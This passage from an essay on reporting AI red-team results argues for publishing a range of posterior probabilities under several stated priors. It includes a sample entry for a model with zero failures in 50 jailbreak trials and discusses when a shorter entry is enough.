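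Showing several priors might change how much weight readers give to the trials. In a laboratory experiment by Reddinger (2024), people looked at a black-and-white grid whose composition represented the prior. Those who saw it for longer were more confident about the prior and gave less weight to new evidence, although in theory their confidence should make no difference on average. If a report makes readers less sure of any one prior, they might therefore give the trials more weight, but reading a safety report is very different from looking at a grid in a laboratory.

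### Four costs of publishing a range

Publishing a range can shift the dispute to the choice of credal set, because adding or removing a single prior can change the range a great deal. Whoever writes the set has considerable influence, even if the team fixes it before the trials. A developer that writes it alone still has a conflict of interest, now in choosing the set. An outside evaluator should therefore be able to add a prior, with reasons, before testing begins. The alternatives also involve choices, such as the two rates in a likelihood ratio. The confidence bound involves the fewest choices, so every entry should include it.

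A wide range is also easy to quote selectively. A developer could advertise "above 0.9999" while a critic cites 0.15. At a National Academies workshop on uncertainty, a speaker recalled how the tobacco industry had misused uncertainty about the health effects of smoking. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which people's existing views on climate change or gun laws affected how they interpreted ambiguous ranges. No format can prevent this, but a report can make it harder by always printing each end of the range with the prior that produced it. The developer's figure would then read "above 0.9999, for someone who was already that sure before the test," which is much less persuasive.

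The trials changed B's opinion a great deal. Printing each assessor's probability before and after testing shows this to readers who would otherwise conclude from a wide range that nobody learned anything from the test.

The last drawback is that readers of a report covering 30 kinds of harm can't be expected to study 30 credal sets, any more than they would read Kaur's 22 fields 30 times. The full entry is worth the space only where the priors in the set lead to different decisions.

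With those precautions, the fifth premise is plausible when a release decision depends on a small test. The evidence for it is indirect because the experiments measured trust, perceived uncertainty and changes in belief, and none tested whether a range of posteriors leads to better release decisions.

### A sample entry

The entry for the running example might look like this, with a cost ratio of L = 10 and so a release cut-off of 0.91.

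| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 0 failures in 50 trials |
| One trial | One specialist attacks the model for a working day in a new session, with nothing carried over |
| Confidence bound | 5.8% (95%, one-sided, no prior) |
| Claim | The failure rate is at most 1% |
| Prior A, Beta(1, 999) | Reason: the previous version's long clean record and stronger safeguards. Probability of the claim: above 0.9999 before testing, above 0.9999 after |
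| Prior B, Beta(1, 1) | Reason: a common default. Probability: 0.01 before, 0.40 after |
| Prior C, Beta(2, 18) | Reason: testers have found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried. Probability: 0.02 before, 0.15 after |
| Range after testing | 0.15 to above 0.9999, for these priors and all mixtures of them, published before the first trial |
| Decision | Depends on the prior. A supports release; B and C do not |
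| Where the decision changes | At a weight of 39% on prior A, for a reader torn between A and C |
| Clean trials needed for all three to support release | 381 |
| Not included in the range | Doubt about whether the specialists noticed every failure, and whether the model behaves the same way in real use |
| Conclusion not supported | "The model is almost certainly acceptable" |

The weight of 39% comes from the rule for mixtures. If a reader gives weight w to A's prior and 1 − w to C's, the probability that the model is acceptable after the clean result is approximately

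[0.952w + 0.073 × 0.15 × (1 − w)] / [0.952w + 0.073 × (1 − w)].

This reaches the cut-off at w = 0.39. A reader with these weights gave the model a 0.40 probability of being acceptable before the trials. A reader who mixes only A and B would need a weight of just 10% on A, because B's prior gave the clean result such a low probability. The entry reports the stricter figure of 39%, since any mixture of the three priors with at least that weight on A supports release.

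Readers who don't think in terms of Beta distributions may prefer a condition from conservative Bayesian inference. Anyone who, before testing, gave a probability of at least 0.86 to a failure rate of 0.1% or less can support release after the 50 clean trials, whatever else they believed about the rate.

Even careful measurements of 20 earlier models could leave the decision open. Suppose 8 of 20 comparable models had matched A's expectations and the other 12 had matched C's. The observed share of 40% is just above the required weight of 39%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 64%.

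The entry omits Kaur's likelihood ratio because a specialist can calculate it from the counts for any two rates. If the team had doubts about its scoring, it should add a second range that allows for scoring errors.

### When a shorter entry is enough

If every prior in the set leads to the same decision, one sentence can replace most of the table. After 500 clean trials, the team could report the counts, a confidence bound of 0.6%, and a probability of at least 0.97, under every listed prior, that the model is acceptable. Ten failures in 50 trials would be just as easy to report, because even A's probability that the model is acceptable would be slightly below one half.

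Some claims don't require a failure rate. If a specialist finds a jailbreak and a colleague reproduces it, the team can report that the model has this weakness. Kaur points out that a reproduced example is strong evidence that a model can produce a harmful output, while a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't. Counts with ordinary intervals are also enough when the team only wants to know whether a new version does better than the old one on the same attacks.

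A team should also leave the range out if it can't say how many independent trials it ran. For example, if it sent 50 prompts in five adaptive sessions, a range based on either 50 or five trials would imply that the team had settled what counts as a trial. It is better to report both numbers, with a confidence bound for each.

For very rare failures, 50 trials can't change the answer much under any prior in the set. Against a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the probability that the model is acceptable would be only about 0.01 even under A, both before and after a clean result. The entry can then give the counts, state that a test this small cannot show that the model meets the threshold, and name the other evidence the decision depends on.
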